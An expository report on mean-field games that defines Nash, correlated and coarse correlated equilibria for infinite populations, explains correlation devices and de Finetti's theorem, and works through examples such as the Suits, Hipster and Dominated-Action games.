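# Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria in mean-field games, and the cost of computing them over a restricted set of policies

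## What is a mean-field game, and what do the three equilibria mean with finitely many players?

A mean-field game is a mathematical model of a very large population of identical, self-interested players, each of whom responds to the behaviour of the population as a whole rather than to any particular player. Researchers have used such games to model crowds, road traffic, financial markets and epidemics. The theory dates from the mid-2000s and is part of game theory, the study of decisions whose outcome depends on what other people decide. Game theorists call a pattern of behaviour an equilibrium if nobody would gain by acting differently. This report covers three kinds of equilibrium: Nash, correlated and coarse correlated. All three are older than mean-field games and are easiest to understand with a finite number of players.

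### From N players to a population

Suppose N players each choose one of M actions at the same time. A full description of the game is a table listing each player's reward for every combination of actions. There are M^N combinations with N rewards each, so the table has N·M^N entries. With two actions per player, the table has 8 entries for two players, about 21 million for twenty, and about 10^32 for a hundred. Muller, Elie and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning Correlated Equilibria in Mean-Field Games* that if the equilibrium gives every action positive probability, computing it requires reading every entry at least once, so the computing time grows at least as fast as the table.

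Far fewer numbers are needed if the players are identical and each player's reward depends only on their own action and on how many others chose each action, because nobody needs to record who did what. For a hundred players with two actions, 200 numbers suffice (two actions of one's own, times the 100 possible counts among the other 99 players). The saving is smaller when there are many actions, and in a game that unfolds over time an "action" is a plan for what to do in every situation, which makes the number of actions, M, enormous. *Learning Equilibria in Mean-Field Games* (Muller, Rowland and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper from largely the same group, notes that polynomial-time methods exist for approximating Nash equilibria in anonymous games of this sort, but describes them as typically too slow for real applications.

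The mean-field approach replaces counts with shares of the population and lets N go to infinity. Two groups developed it independently. Lasry and Lions (2007), in *Mean field games*, took the name from statistical mechanics, where physicists describe the combined effect of many particles without following each one. Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006), in *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games*, came from control engineering and started from the observation that each agent is influenced significantly by the population as a whole but negligibly by any other single agent. Their procedure takes the population's behaviour as given, finds one agent's best strategy against it, and requires that this strategy reproduce the assumed behaviour when everyone adopts it.

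Economists had studied games with a continuum of players since the 1960s, mostly without a time dimension. According to *Learning in Mean Field Games* (Laurière, Perrin and colleagues, 2022), mean-field game theory differs because it doesn't have to represent the continuum itself, only one typical member, called the representative player, and one distribution.

In a popular example from that survey, people choose where to put their towels on a beach. They want to be near the ice-cream stall but away from the crowd, so the reward for a spot is minus its distance from the stall, minus the logarithm of the density of people there. Suppose the beach has three spots, at distances 0, 1 and 2. Nobody wants to move when all three spots give the same reward, which happens when the shares of people at them are proportional to 1, e^(−1) and e^(−2), or about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. These shares describe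 the equilibrium whether the beach holds a thousand people or a million.

### States, policies and the mean-field flow

Most mean-field games have a time dimension. At each time t = 0, 1, …, T, a player is in a state x, such as a position or a health status, and takes an action a, where x and a come from finite sets. The player collects a reward r(x, a, μ_t) and moves to a new state x′ with probability p(x′ | x, a, μ_t). The distribution of the population over states at time t is μ_t, so μ_t(x) is the share of players in state x. All players draw their initial state from the same distribution μ_0.

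A policy π is a rule that says what to do in each state, and π(a | x) is the probability that it assigns to action a in state x. A deterministic policy picks a single action in each state. With finitely many states and actions there are finitely many deterministic policies, and Π denotes the set of them. (If behaviour may depend on the time, one counts the time as part of the state.)

When everyone follows π, the population moves according to

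μ_{t+1}(x′) = Σ_{x,a} μ_t(x) π(a | x) p(x′ | x, a, μ_t).

In words, the share of players in x′ tomorrow is the sum of everyone who arrives there from somewhere today. The whole sequence μ = (μ_0, …, μ_T) is the mean-field flow. The expected return of the representative player, who plays π while the population follows a flow μ, is

J(π, μ) = E[ Σ_t r(x_t, a_t, μ_t) ],

the average total reward along the player's own random path. The two arguments of J are separate. The player's policy determines the player's own path, while μ fixes the conditions met along the way.

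An epidemic model in Guo and Laurière's *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) illustrates the separation. Each player is either susceptible or infected, and either socialises or keeps a distance. Susceptible players who socialise catch the disease with a probability proportional to the infected share, and those who keep their distance do not catch it. Suppose, for illustration, that half the population starts out infected, the infection probability is 0.8 times the infected share, and an infected player recovers with probability 0.3 per period. If everyone socialises, the infected share after one period is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.55. If one player keeps a distance instead, that player's probability of being infected is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, but the population's infected share is still 0.55. Suppose also that each period of illness reduces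 a player's payoff by 1 and each period of distancing reduces it by 0.05. Over times 0 and 1, the expected payoff is −1.05 from socialising and −0.95 from distancing. Universal socialising is therefore not stable, because any individual would gain 0.10 by distancing.

That one player does not move μ is an idealisation. With N players, a player who changes state shifts two of the population shares by 1/N each, and the shift disappears in the limit. Muller, Rowland and colleagues put it in terms of scale: only a change of behaviour wide enough to alter the distribution can alter the reward function. The assumption buys a great deal of simplicity. Once μ is fixed, the representative player faces an ordinary one-person decision problem, and this problem is a linear programme, which means maximising a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities, a task that standard algorithms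 perform efficiently. Guo and Laurière write it out. The unknowns d_t(x, a) ≥ 0 are the probabilities that the player is in state x and takes action a at time t, and the programme is to

maximise Σ_{t,x,a} d_t(x, a) r(x, a, μ_t)

subject to Σ_a d_0(x, a) = μ_0(x) and Σ_a d_{t+1}(x′, a) = Σ_{x,a} d_t(x, a) p(x′ | x, a, μ_t).

The constraints say only that probability starts in the right place and that none of it appears or vanishes on the way.

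Members of a population can play different policies. A population distribution ν gives the share of players using each policy in Π. It is a point in the simplex Δ(Π), the set of all lists of non-negative shares that add up to one. For three policies, the simplex is a triangle with a pure policy at each corner. The distribution ν produces the flow μ(ν). If the transition probabilities p do not depend on the population, μ(ν) is the weighted average Σ_π ν(π) μ^π, where μ^π is the flow when everyone plays π. If they do depend on it, as in the epidemic, players using one policy affect the transitions of players using another. We can still compute μ(ν) forward one period at a time, but in general no such simple formula exists.

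### Three equilibria for N players

Return to a game with N players, and let J_i(π_i, π_{−i}) be what player i earns on average by playing π_i while the others play π_{−i}. In a Nash equilibrium, which John Nash introduced in 1950, no player gains by a change of policy that the others do not match:

J_i(π_i′, π_{−i}) ≤ J_i(π_i, π_{−i}) for every player i and every alternative π_i′.

Players may randomise, but only independently of one another, and an equilibrium in which they do is called mixed. When deciding whether to deviate, a player knows the others' strategies, including the probabilities, but not the outcomes of their randomisation.

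In 1974 Robert Aumann dropped the independence. In his version an outside mechanism, the correlation device, draws a complete list of policies (π_1, …, π_N) from a publicly known distribution ρ and shows each player their own entry as a recommendation. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if

E_{π∼ρ}[ J_i(u(π_i), π_{−i}) − J_i(π_i, π_{−i}) ] ≤ 0 for every player i and every function u from Π to Π.

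The function u is a plan for disobeying, such as "when the recommendation is A, play B; otherwise comply". When deciding, a player knows ρ and their own recommendation. They can infer the others' likely recommendations from these but cannot see them. The player also assumes that everybody else complies.

A traffic light is the usual example of a correlated equilibrium. Two drivers arrive at once at a crossing with no traffic laws. A driver who goes while the other stops earns 1, a driver who stops earns 0, and if both go, each earns −10. The light shows green to one driver and red to the other, with equal probability. A driver who sees green expects the other to stop, so going (1) beats stopping (0). A driver who sees red expects the other to go, so stopping (0) beats going (−10). Both therefore obey the light, and each earns 0.5 on average. Without the light there are three Nash equilibria.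 In two of them, one particular driver always yields, and in the third, each driver goes with probability 1/11, so both earn 0 on average and occasionally crash.

Coarse correlated equilibrium weakens the requirement further. Campi, Cannerozzi and Tzouanas (2026), in *Optimal Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Mean Field Games*, trace the idea to James Hannan's work on repeated play (1957), where it is implicit, and to Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial (1978), who made it explicit. Aumann's inequality now has to hold only for constant functions u. Before the draw, knowing only ρ, the player either commits to following whatever recommendation comes or opts out and plays one fixed policy without ever seeing the recommendation. Every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse correlated one, because its inequality holds for all functions u, including constant ones.

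A coarse correlated equilibrium need not be a correlated equilibrium. Suppose drivers at the crossing have a third action, going while sounding the horn, which has the same payoff as going, less 0.1. The device recommends "horn" to one driver and "stop" to the other, again with equal probability. Following it earns 0.45 on average. A driver who opts out in advance can always stop, for 0, always go, for 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−10) = −4.5, or always sound the horn, which is worse still. No driver gains by opting out, so the device is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But a driver who has already heard "horn" knows that the other driver will stop and would do better to go quietly, so the device is not a correlated equilibrium. Coarse correlated equilibria can thus recommend actions that no sensible player would choose after hearing the recommendation, and whether they are a reasonable prediction depends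 on whether players can commit in advance.

Campi, Cannerozzi and Fischer (2024) observe in *Coarse correlated equilibria for continuous time mean field games* that the correlation may simply result from players learning through repeated play, so the mediator need not be a person. They also note that when ρ draws each player's policy independently, a recommendation gives a player no information about the others, and a coarse correlated equilibrium reduces to a Nash equilibrium.

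This independence also distinguishes Nash equilibria mathematically from the other two. In a finite game, the conditions for correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium are linear inequalities in the probabilities that make up ρ. The solutions therefore form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two solutions is also a solution, and a linear programme can find one, though it has M^N unknowns if written out naively. The set of Nash equilibria need not be convex. "The first driver goes, the second stops" and "the second goes, the first stops" are both Nash equilibria, but the traffic light's even mixture of them is not, because two drivers randomising independently cannot produce it.

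### Hipsters and suits

How many Nash equilibria a mean-field game has depends largely on whether players like or dislike company. Lasry and Lions introduced a condition that captures the dislike. A game is monotonic if

⟨μ − μ′, r(·, μ) − r(·, μ′)⟩ ≤ 0 for all μ and μ′,

where the brackets mean multiplying entry by entry and adding up. Think of the population shifting from μ′ to μ. The inequality says that the states which gain players tend to be those whose reward falls. If the reward for a state is a fixed amount minus λ times the share of players there, with λ > 0, the left-hand side is −λ times the sum of the squared differences between μ and μ′, which is never positive.

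Guo and Laurière use a stricter version, in which the inequality is strict whenever μ and μ′ differ and the transitions do not depend on the population. All Nash equilibria then share the same flow. To prove this for a game with a single decision, where a player's state is the action chosen, suppose μ and μ′ are different equilibria. No player gains by switching from μ to μ′ when the population is at μ, or from μ′ to μ when it is at μ′. Adding these two conditions gives ⟨μ − μ′, r(·, μ) − r(·, μ′)⟩ ≥ 0, which contradicts the strict inequality. The weak inequality does not guarantee a unique flow. If every action always gives zero reward, the weak inequality holds and every behaviour is an equilibrium.

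Muller et al. (2022) contrast two games about clothes. In the Hipster game, each player buys item A or item B and wants to stand out, so the less common item gives a higher reward, for example −μ(A) for A and −μ(B) for B. If more than half the population wears A, everyone wearing A would rather wear B, and vice versa. The game is monotonic, and its only Nash equilibrium is an even split, with each player choosing A with probability 1/2.

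The Suits game reverses the rewards, so players want to match the crowd. Choosing A gives a reward of μ(A), and choosing B gives μ(B). Everyone choosing A is a Nash equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing B. The even split is a third, because both items then give a reward of 1/2 and nobody gains by switching. Monotonicity fails because the left-hand side of the inequality is 2 when μ has everyone in A and μ′ has everyone in B.

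The third equilibrium depends on players being negligible. If N players were split evenly, a player who switched sides would raise the other side's share by 1/N and so gain 1/N. In an infinite population the gain is zero, so the even split is an equilibrium, even though everyone earns 1/2 and could earn 1 if all wore the same thing. No player can bring that about alone, and the definition of Nash equilibrium includes no way for the players to agree on A or B, which a shared signal would provide.

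## How are the three equilibria defined when the population is infinite?

A coin toss would solve the coordination problem in the Suits game. Suppose an announcer tosses a coin in public and asks everybody to wear A after heads and B after tails. Anyone who disobeys wears an outfit nobody else is wearing and earns 0 instead of 1, so everybody obeys and earns 1. The announcer is a correlation device in Aumann's sense, but Aumann's definition assumes a finite number of players and has to be adapted for an infinite population.

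### From named players to shares

With N players, the device is a probability distribution over lists (π_1, …, π_N) that contain one policy for each named player. Extending this definition to infinite lists raises two problems. There are uncountably many such lists even with two policies, so we can't tabulate their probabilities. More seriously, an infinite list may not determine what anyone earns. Suppose player 1 gets A, the next two players get B, the next four get A, the next eight get B, and so on. The share of A among the first n players keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds as n grows, so there is no population distribution for the rewards to depend on. Muller and colleagues conclude in their 2022 paper that there is no direct, general way to define a joint strategy for infinitely many unique players.

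They get around this by using anonymity. Since it makes no difference to a player who among the others uses which policy, the device only needs to draw the shares, a list ν_N of multiples of 1/N, and then deal out policies at random so that the shares come out exactly as drawn. For a hundred players and three policies there are 5,151 possible lists of shares, compared with about 5 × 10^47 lists of named players. Let 𝒥(π_i, ν_{−i}) be what player i earns from π_i when the other players' shares are ν_{−i}. The condition for a correlated equilibrium becomes

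E_{ν_N∼ρ, π_i∼ν_N}[ 𝒥(u(π_i), ν_{−i}) − 𝒥(π_i, ν_{−i}) ] ≤ 0 for every function u from Π to Π.

Muller and colleagues prove that the devices satisfying this condition correspond one-to-one with the ordinary correlated equilibria that treat all players alike. The new form excludes devices that favour a particular player, such as one that always lets the same driver go first.

The traffic light fits this form. It always draws the same shares, half "go" and half "stop", and only who gets which is random. A driver who sees green learns that the other driver has red, because there is only one green between them. In an infinite population, removing one player doesn't change the shares among the rest, so a recommendation can only give a player information about which shares the device drew.

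### The correlation device

As N grows, the possible lists of shares form an ever finer grid that fills the simplex Δ(Π). A mean-field correlation device is a probability distribution ρ ∈ P(Δ(Π)) over that simplex, where P denotes the set of probability distributions over an infinite set.

The device draws a population distribution ν from ρ. It then recommends to each player a policy drawn from ν, so that a share ν(π) of the population receives the recommendation π. Players know ρ and their own recommendation, but they do not see ν. What they can do is update their beliefs about ν by Bayes' rule. If ρ has finitely many possible draws, a player who receives π assigns to each of them the probability

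ρ(ν | π) = ν(π) ρ(ν) / ρ_Π(π), where ρ_Π(π) = Σ_{ν′} ν′(π) ρ(ν′).

The denominator ρ_Π(π) is the overall probability of receiving π. For a device with a continuum of possible draws, an integral replaces the sum.

For an example, take the Suits game and a device that draws one of two population distributions with equal probability. Under ν_1, 80 per cent of the players receive A and 20 per cent receive B. Under ν_2 the figures are the other way round. Before hearing anything, a player gives each draw a probability of 1/2. The overall probability of receiving A is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. A player who receives A therefore believes in ν_1 with probability

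0.8 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.8

and in ν_2 with probability 0.2. The share of the population that this player expects to wear A rises from 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. One's own recommendation works like a poll with a single respondent: policies that many people receive are the ones a player is most likely to receive too.

### Why recommendations must take this form

A theorem by the probabilist Bruno de Finetti shows that every way of assigning policies to an infinite population of interchangeable players amounts to drawing ν first and the individual policies afterwards.

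A sequence of random variables X_1, X_2, … is exchangeable if its joint distribution stays the same when finitely many of its members are reordered. Independent tosses of one coin are exchangeable. So is a sequence that repeats the result of a single toss, even though its entries are completely dependent. De Finetti's theorem states that an infinite sequence is exchangeable if and only if its members are independent and identically distributed conditional on some random variable. *Exchangeable Equilibria, Part I* (Stein, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2013) explains that when the X_i take values in a finite set, an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone had secretly drawn a distribution over the set and then drawn X_1, X_2, … independently from it.

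Let X_i be the recommendation to player i. If the players' names carry no information, the recommendations are exchangeable, so by the theorem there is a hidden ν in Δ(Π), drawn from a distribution ρ. The share of players who receive π converges to ν(π) with probability one, by the law of large numbers. An exchangeable device therefore has probability zero of producing a list like the one with ever longer blocks of A and B.

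A finite exchangeable sequence need not be a mixture of independent draws. Stein and colleagues give the example of a bag with 4 white and 6 black balls, drawn one by one without replacement. The sequence of colours is exchangeable, but the draws are not independent or a mixture of independent draws. The first ball is white with probability 0.4, and if it is, the second is white with probability only 3/9. A device that deals out fixed shares to N players works like this bag, but the dependence shrinks as N grows. With 40 white balls out of 100, the second probability is 39/99, or about 0.394, and with 40 million out of 100 million it is almost exactly 0.4.

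### Players who always do the opposite

Because of this difference, some correlated behaviour between two players has no counterpart in an infinite population. A device like the traffic light can always give two players opposite actions, but no ρ can do this for two players picked at random from an infinite population.

To see why, consider the probability that the first of two random players receives π and the second receives π′. Given ν, the two recommendations are independent, so this probability is the average of ν(π)ν(π′) over the draws of ν. Collected in a matrix, these averages are E[νν^T], with ν written as a column. For any list of numbers z, one for each policy,

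z^T E[νν^T] z = E[ (Σ_π z(π) ν(π))² ] ≥ 0,

because a square is never negative. A symmetric matrix with this property is called positive semidefinite. With two actions A and B, set z = (1, −1). The left-hand side is then the probability that the two players receive the same action minus the probability that they receive different ones. Since this can't be negative, two random players match at least half the time. The matrix for players who always do the opposite has 0 on the diagonal and 1/2 in the other two places, and for this matrix the expression equals −1.

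In a finite population, a correlation device can give two random players different actions more often when the population is smaller. For an even number N of players, it does this best by giving each action to exactly half of them. Two random players then differ with probability N/(2(N − 1)), which is 1 for two players, 2/3 for four, 5/9 for ten and about 0.505 for a hundred.

Stein and colleagues also give an argument that doesn't use matrices. At a large conference of game theorists who are all named Alice, two participants must each answer "My name is Alice" or "My name is Bob", and they win if their answers differ. Nothing distinguishes the participants, so if one pair were certain to give different answers, every pair would be. But with only two answers available, at least two of any three participants must give the same one, so no pair can be certain to win.

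The matrix of pair probabilities that a device produces must be positive semidefinite. Stein and colleagues note from earlier work that, with up to four policies, every symmetric positive semidefinite matrix with non-negative entries that sum to one comes from some ρ. With five or more policies, some of these matrices do not come from any ρ.

Traffic lights can still work in large cities because the limit applies to policies, and two players who follow the same policy can act differently if their states differ. If a driver's state includes the direction of travel, the device can choose with equal probability between "go if you are travelling north–south, otherwise stop" and the reverse, and recommend its choice to everybody. Of two drivers on crossing roads, one then always goes and the other stops. More generally, Stein and colleagues note that symmetry breaks whenever the players have information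 that distinguishes them, such as their types or a shared history.

### The three definitions

A mean-field Nash equilibrium (MFNE) is a population distribution ν such that

J(π′, μ(ν)) ≤ Σ_π ν(π) J(π, μ(ν)) for every π′ in Π.

The left side is what one player would earn by playing π′, and the right side is the average return in the population. Both sides use the same flow μ(ν), because one player's deviation does not change it. An average can equal the maximum only if every term with positive weight does, so every policy in use at an MFNE earns as much as the best available one. Checking deterministic policies π′ is enough, since a player who randomises earns an average of what deterministic policies earn. Muller and colleagues state the definition for a single, possibly random policy that everyone follows. The two versions match if we read ν as the policy π(ν), under which each player draws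 a deterministic policy from ν at the start and keeps to it.

A mean-field correlated equilibrium (MFCE) is a correlation device ρ such that

E_{ν∼ρ, π∼ν}[ J(u(π), μ(ν)) − J(π, μ(ν)) ] ≤ 0 for every function u from Π to Π.

The function u, called a swap map, is a plan for disobeying, as in the finite case. It may depend on π but not on ν, because the player sees only π.

A mean-field coarse correlated equilibrium (MFCCE) has to satisfy the same inequality only for constant u. If π′ is the one policy that u always returns, the condition reads

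E_{ν∼ρ}[ J(π′, μ(ν)) ] ≤ E_{ν∼ρ, π∼ν}[ J(π, μ(ν)) ] for every π′ in Π.

With ten policies there are ten constant maps and 10^10 swap maps in all. Fortunately, 90 inequalities suffice to check an MFCE. Define the gain from replacing π with π′ as

G(π, π′) = E_{ν∼ρ}[ ν(π) ( J(π′, μ(ν)) − J(π, μ(ν)) ) ].

G(π, π′) equals ρ_Π(π) times the gain that a player with recommendation π expects from playing π′ instead. The total gain from a swap map u is Σ_π G(π, u(π)), so if no G(π, π′) is positive, no swap map has a positive total gain. Conversely, a swap map that replaces π with π′ and leaves every other policy unchanged gains G(π, π′), so at an MFCE no G(π, π′) can be positive. The 2021 paper by Muller and colleagues uses the pairwise inequalities G(π, π′) ≤ 0 as its definition of an MFCE.

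The device from the Suits example is an MFCE. A player who is told to wear A expects a return of 0.68 from wearing A and 0.32 from wearing B, so obeying is better, and the same holds for B with the letters exchanged. Everyone therefore gets 0.68 on average. The device is also an MFCCE, because a player who opts out and always wears the same item gets 0.5.

In the Hipster game, where players want to avoid the crowd, the same device gives neither a correlated nor a coarse correlated equilibrium. A player told to wear A again expects 68 per cent of the population to wear A, so wearing A now returns −0.68 and wearing B returns −0.32. Obeying earns −0.68 on average, while opting out and always wearing A earns −0.5.

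A player who opts out of a coarse correlated equilibrium can still respond to their own state, because the constant map returns a whole policy π′ rather than a single action. Similarly, in Campi and colleagues' continuous-time definition, a player who ignores the moderator may use any plan based on their own initial state and random shocks, which are independent of the moderator's draw. They also impose a consistency condition: given the random flow that the moderator has drawn, the states and actions of players who comply must follow that flow. A device that draws ν needs no separate condition, because μ(ν) is by construction the flow that ν produces. Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala (2021), in *Convergence and Correlation in Large Games*, developed parallel notions for large games without a time dimension under the name correlated Wardrop equilibria.

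The MFCE also corresponds to a type of equilibrium in two-player games. Suppose each player meets one random opponent and earns R(π, π′) by playing π against π′. The return is then Σ_{π′} R(π, π′) ν(π′), which is linear in ν, so the gains G depend on ρ only through the matrix E[νν^T]. A device is an MFCE exactly when this matrix is an exchangeable equilibrium of the two-player game. Stein and colleagues use this term for a correlated equilibrium in which the players' actions are independent and identically distributed given some hidden variable, which here is ν.

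### What ε measures

Algorithms usually find approximate equilibria, in which deviating gains at most some small ε. For an MFNE or an MFCCE, the inequality is relaxed by ε. For an MFCE, Muller and colleagues define the approximation differently in their 2021 and 2022 papers. In 2021, they require G(π, π′) ≤ ε for each pair of policies. In 2022, they require Σ_π G(π, u(π)) ≤ ε for each swap map u, which limits the total gain from all replacements.

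The failed device in the Hipster game gives different values under the two conventions. A player who receives A, which happens with probability 0.5, gains 0.36 by switching to B, so G(A, B) = 0.18. By symmetry, G(B, A) = 0.18, so the device is a 0.18-MFCE by the 2021 definition. A swap map can make both replacements, for a total gain of 0.36, so the device is only a 0.36-MFCE by the 2022 definition.

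In general, the best swap map picks the best replacement for each policy and adds up the gains. With n policies, the 2022 value of ε is therefore between 1 and n times the 2021 value. For a list of 100 policies, a tolerance of 0.01 per pair could allow a total gain of 1. Because a constant map is a swap map, an ε-MFCE in the 2022 sense is always an ε-MFCCE. An ε-MFCE in the 2021 sense is only guaranteed to be an (n − 1)ε-MFCCE, because a player who opts out in favour of π′ replaces up to n − 1 other policies at once.

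The experiments in the 2021 paper use another measure, the CE gap. It averages over the beliefs ρ(ν | π) and omits the factor ρ_Π(π), so a gain counts in full no matter how rarely the device recommends π. Comparing reported values of ε therefore depends on knowing which of these quantities they refer to. At ε = 0, the pairwise and swap-map definitions agree, since both require that no G(π, π′) is positive.

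### Private and public recommendations

So far, each player has seen only their own recommendation. Muller and colleagues also consider devices that announce ν to everybody. All players then follow the same policy π(ν), and each knows what the rest of the population is doing. Muller and colleagues call such a device homogeneous because it recommends one, possibly random, policy to the whole population. The coin toss at the start of this section is an example.

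A player who knows ν can disobey more cleverly. Deviations are now functions u that assign a policy, possibly a random one, to each announced policy π(ν). The device is a homogeneous correlated equilibrium if

E_{ν∼ρ}[ J(u(π(ν)), μ(ν)) − J(π(ν), μ(ν)) ] ≤ 0 for every such u.

This condition is much stricter than the one for private recommendations. In fact, an exact homogeneous correlated equilibrium recommends only Nash equilibria. To prove it, suppose the device announces some ν* with positive probability. Choose the function u that replaces π(ν*) with a policy π′ and leaves every other announcement alone. All terms in the average vanish except one, and what remains is

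ρ(ν*) [ J(π′, μ(ν*)) − J(π(ν*), μ(ν*)) ] ≤ 0.

Dividing by ρ(ν*) shows that no π′ beats π(ν*) when the population plays ν*, which is the definition of an MFNE. If no single ν has positive probability under ρ, let u return a best response to every announcement. The gain is then never negative, and its average can't be positive, so it must be zero with probability one. Conversely, if every announcement is a Nash equilibrium, nobody gains by disobeying any of them.

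For an approximate equilibrium with tolerance ε, the same division shows that ν* is an approximate Nash equilibrium with tolerance ε/ρ(ν*). If ε is 0.01 and the device announces ν* one time in a hundred, this tolerance is 1, which may impose no restriction.

Stein and colleagues note the corresponding fact for two-player games, that if both players know the hidden state of the world, their play given that state is a Nash equilibrium. They may still randomize independently, since a Nash equilibrium can be mixed.

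The device with the 80–20 split is an MFCE of the Suits game only because players are not told which population distribution it has drawn. Neither of its two distributions is a Nash equilibrium. If the device announced ν_1, the 20 per cent told to wear B would know that they were in the minority, and each could raise their return from 0.2 to 0.8 by switching. They comply only because they believe, mistakenly in this case, that they are probably in the majority.

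*Correlated equilibria and mean field games* (Campi and Fischer, 2020) describes a device by the joint distribution of one player's policy and the flow, and gives an example that plays out over time. Players start evenly split between two states, +1 and −1, and make two moves. Without effort, a player's next state is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Effort slightly lowers a player's payoff but raises the probability of staying in the same state to 3/4. After each move, players are better off in the more crowded state.

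In the simplest version, the device chooses among four flows with equal probability. In one, about 56 per cent of the players are in state +1 after the first move and about 58 per cent after the second. In another, +1 is the more crowded state after the first move and the population is evenly split after the second. The other two are mirror images of these. For each flow, half the players receive a policy that helps produce it, such as "make an effort whenever you are in +1", and the other half receive "never make an effort".

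A player who receives one of the active policies can deduce the flow, because each of those policies occurs with only one flow. A player who receives "never make an effort" considers all four flows equally likely, so they have no reason to prefer either state or to incur the cost of effort. If the device revealed ν, the idle half of the players would learn which state was about to fill up, and they would all start making an effort if its cost were low enough.

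In the Suits game, players earn less with the private device (0.68) than with the public coin toss (1). But private information can also raise returns. Stein and colleagues construct a two-player game with three strategies in which players who act on private information earn more on average than at any symmetric Nash equilibrium. A public announcement could not match that, because it could only select among Nash equilibria.

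## How do the three sets of equilibria relate, and does each always exist?

Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. A correlation device that publicly announces its draw can only select among Nash equilibria, but private recommendations allow other equilibria as well. How much larger each set is depends on the game, and the smaller sets can be empty when rewards are discontinuous.

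### The chain of inclusions

To compare a Nash equilibrium with a correlation device, we write δ_ν for the device that always draws the population distribution ν. It has one atom (a point with positive probability). Players know in advance what it will draw, so they learn nothing from their recommendations.

If ν is an MFNE, then δ_ν is an MFCE. Let V = Σ_π ν(π) J(π, μ(ν)) be the average return in the population. By definition, no policy earns more than V against the flow μ(ν), so a player who is told π and plays u(π) earns at most V, for any swap map u. Obeying earns V on average, so no swap map has a positive expected gain. If ν is only an ε-MFNE, the player who swaps earns at most V + ε, and δ_ν is an ε-MFCE in the 2022 sense, which limits the total gain of each swap map.

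As with finitely many players, every MFCE is an MFCCE because constant maps are swap maps.

A mean-field coarse correlated equilibrium (MFCCE) is also a Nash equilibrium (MFNE) if its correlation device has only one atom. With ρ = δ_ν, the expectation over draws disappears from the coarse condition, which becomes the definition of an MFNE. Likewise, an ε-MFCCE with one atom is an ε-MFNE. A correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium that isn't a Nash equilibrium must therefore draw at least two different population distributions.

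### Mixing devices and mixing populations

The set of MFCEs is convex, and so is the set of MFCCEs. For two devices ρ_0 and ρ_1 and a number α between 0 and 1, the mixture αρ_1 + (1 − α)ρ_0 uses ρ_1 with probability α and ρ_0 otherwise, without telling the players which. The expected gain from any fixed swap map under the mixture is α times its gain under ρ_1 plus 1 − α times its gain under ρ_0. If neither gain is positive, their weighted average isn't either. Likewise, if both gains are at most ε, their weighted average is too, so the sets of ε-equilibria are also convex.

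The set of Nash equilibria need not be convex, as in the crossing with two drivers. In the Suits game, everyone wearing A is a Nash equilibrium, and so is everyone wearing B. Mixing these equilibria in the simplex Δ(Π) can give a population with 70 per cent in A and 30 per cent in B, which is not a Nash equilibrium because those in B earn 0.3 and could earn 0.7 in A. A device that puts the whole population in A with probability 0.7 and in B with probability 0.3 also mixes the two equilibria, and it is an MFCE.

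More generally, any device that draws only Nash equilibria is an MFCE. Koessler and colleagues start the chain of inclusions with mixtures of Nash equilibria instead of single Nash equilibria. These mixtures are correlated equilibria, which are in turn coarse correlated equilibria. But some MFCEs draw distributions that aren't Nash equilibria, as the 80–20 device in the Suits game does.

Koessler and colleagues illustrate this with a bar that is pleasant when moderately full. Staying at home costs 1. Going costs max{2 − 4y, 4y − 2}, where y is the share of the population that goes, so the cost is 2 if the bar is empty or full and 0 if half the population goes. The game has three Nash equilibria, with y equal to 0, 1/4 and 3/4, and everyone's cost is 1 in all of them.

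Suppose a device draws y = 0 with probability 1/3 and y = 1/2 with probability 2/3. A player who is told to go knows that the bar will be half full, so going has a cost of 0. A player who is told to stay at home considers the two draws equally likely, since y = 1/2 is twice as likely as y = 0 but tells only half as many people to stay at home. Going would cost this player 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1 on average, the same as staying. Nobody gains by disobeying, so the device is an MFCE, with an average cost of 2/3. Yet y = 1/2 is not a Nash equilibrium, because everyone at home would want to go if they knew that the bar would be half full.

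### An action that nobody should play

The step from correlated to coarse correlated equilibria can be much larger. Muller and colleagues show this with what they call the Dominated-Action game, in which players choose among three actions:

r(A, μ) = μ(A) + μ(C), r(B, μ) = μ(B), r(C, μ) = μ(A) + μ(C) − 0.05.

We can think of it as the Suits game with an added item, C, which is a slightly damaged version of A. People who wear A or C match each other, but C is worth 0.05 less whatever the others do, so A strictly dominates C.

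No Nash equilibrium uses C, and without C the game is the Suits game, so there are three Nash equilibria: everyone plays A, everyone plays B, or the population splits equally between A and B and everyone earns 1/2. No correlated equilibrium recommends C either, because a player told to play C gains 0.05 by playing A instead. The pairwise gain is G(C, A) = 0.05 ρ_Π(C), which is positive whenever the device recommends C with positive probability.

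Coarse correlated equilibria can recommend C. Consider devices that send everyone the same action: A with probability α, B with probability β and C with probability γ. A player who always obeys earns 1 when the recommendation is A or B and 0.95 when it is C, which comes to 1 − 0.05γ on average. The player can instead opt out and always play one action:

- Always playing A earns 1 unless the population is playing B, so it earns 1 − β on average. This is no better than obeying if β ≥ 0.05γ.
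- Always playing B earns β. This is never better than obeying, because β ≤ 1 − γ ≤ 1 − 0.05γ.
- Always playing C earns 0.05 less than always playing A, so it adds no further condition.

The coarse condition is therefore β ≥ 0.05γ. γ is largest when α = 0 and β = 1 − γ, which gives γ = 1/1.05, or about 95 per cent. This device recommends C to everyone 20 times out of 21 and B the remaining time. A player who opts out and always plays A gains 0.05 each of the 20 times the others play C but loses 1 the one time they play B, so the gains and losses cancel.

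Devices that split the population can't exceed this limit. Let b be the share of players told to play B in a given draw. Obeying earns (1 − b)² + b² on average, minus 0.05 for each recommendation of C, while always playing A earns 1 − b. The coarse condition for A is therefore E[b(2b − 1)] ≥ 0.05 ρ_Π(C). Since E[b(2b − 1)] ≤ E[b] ≤ 1 − ρ_Π(C), ρ_Π(C) is again at most 1/1.05.

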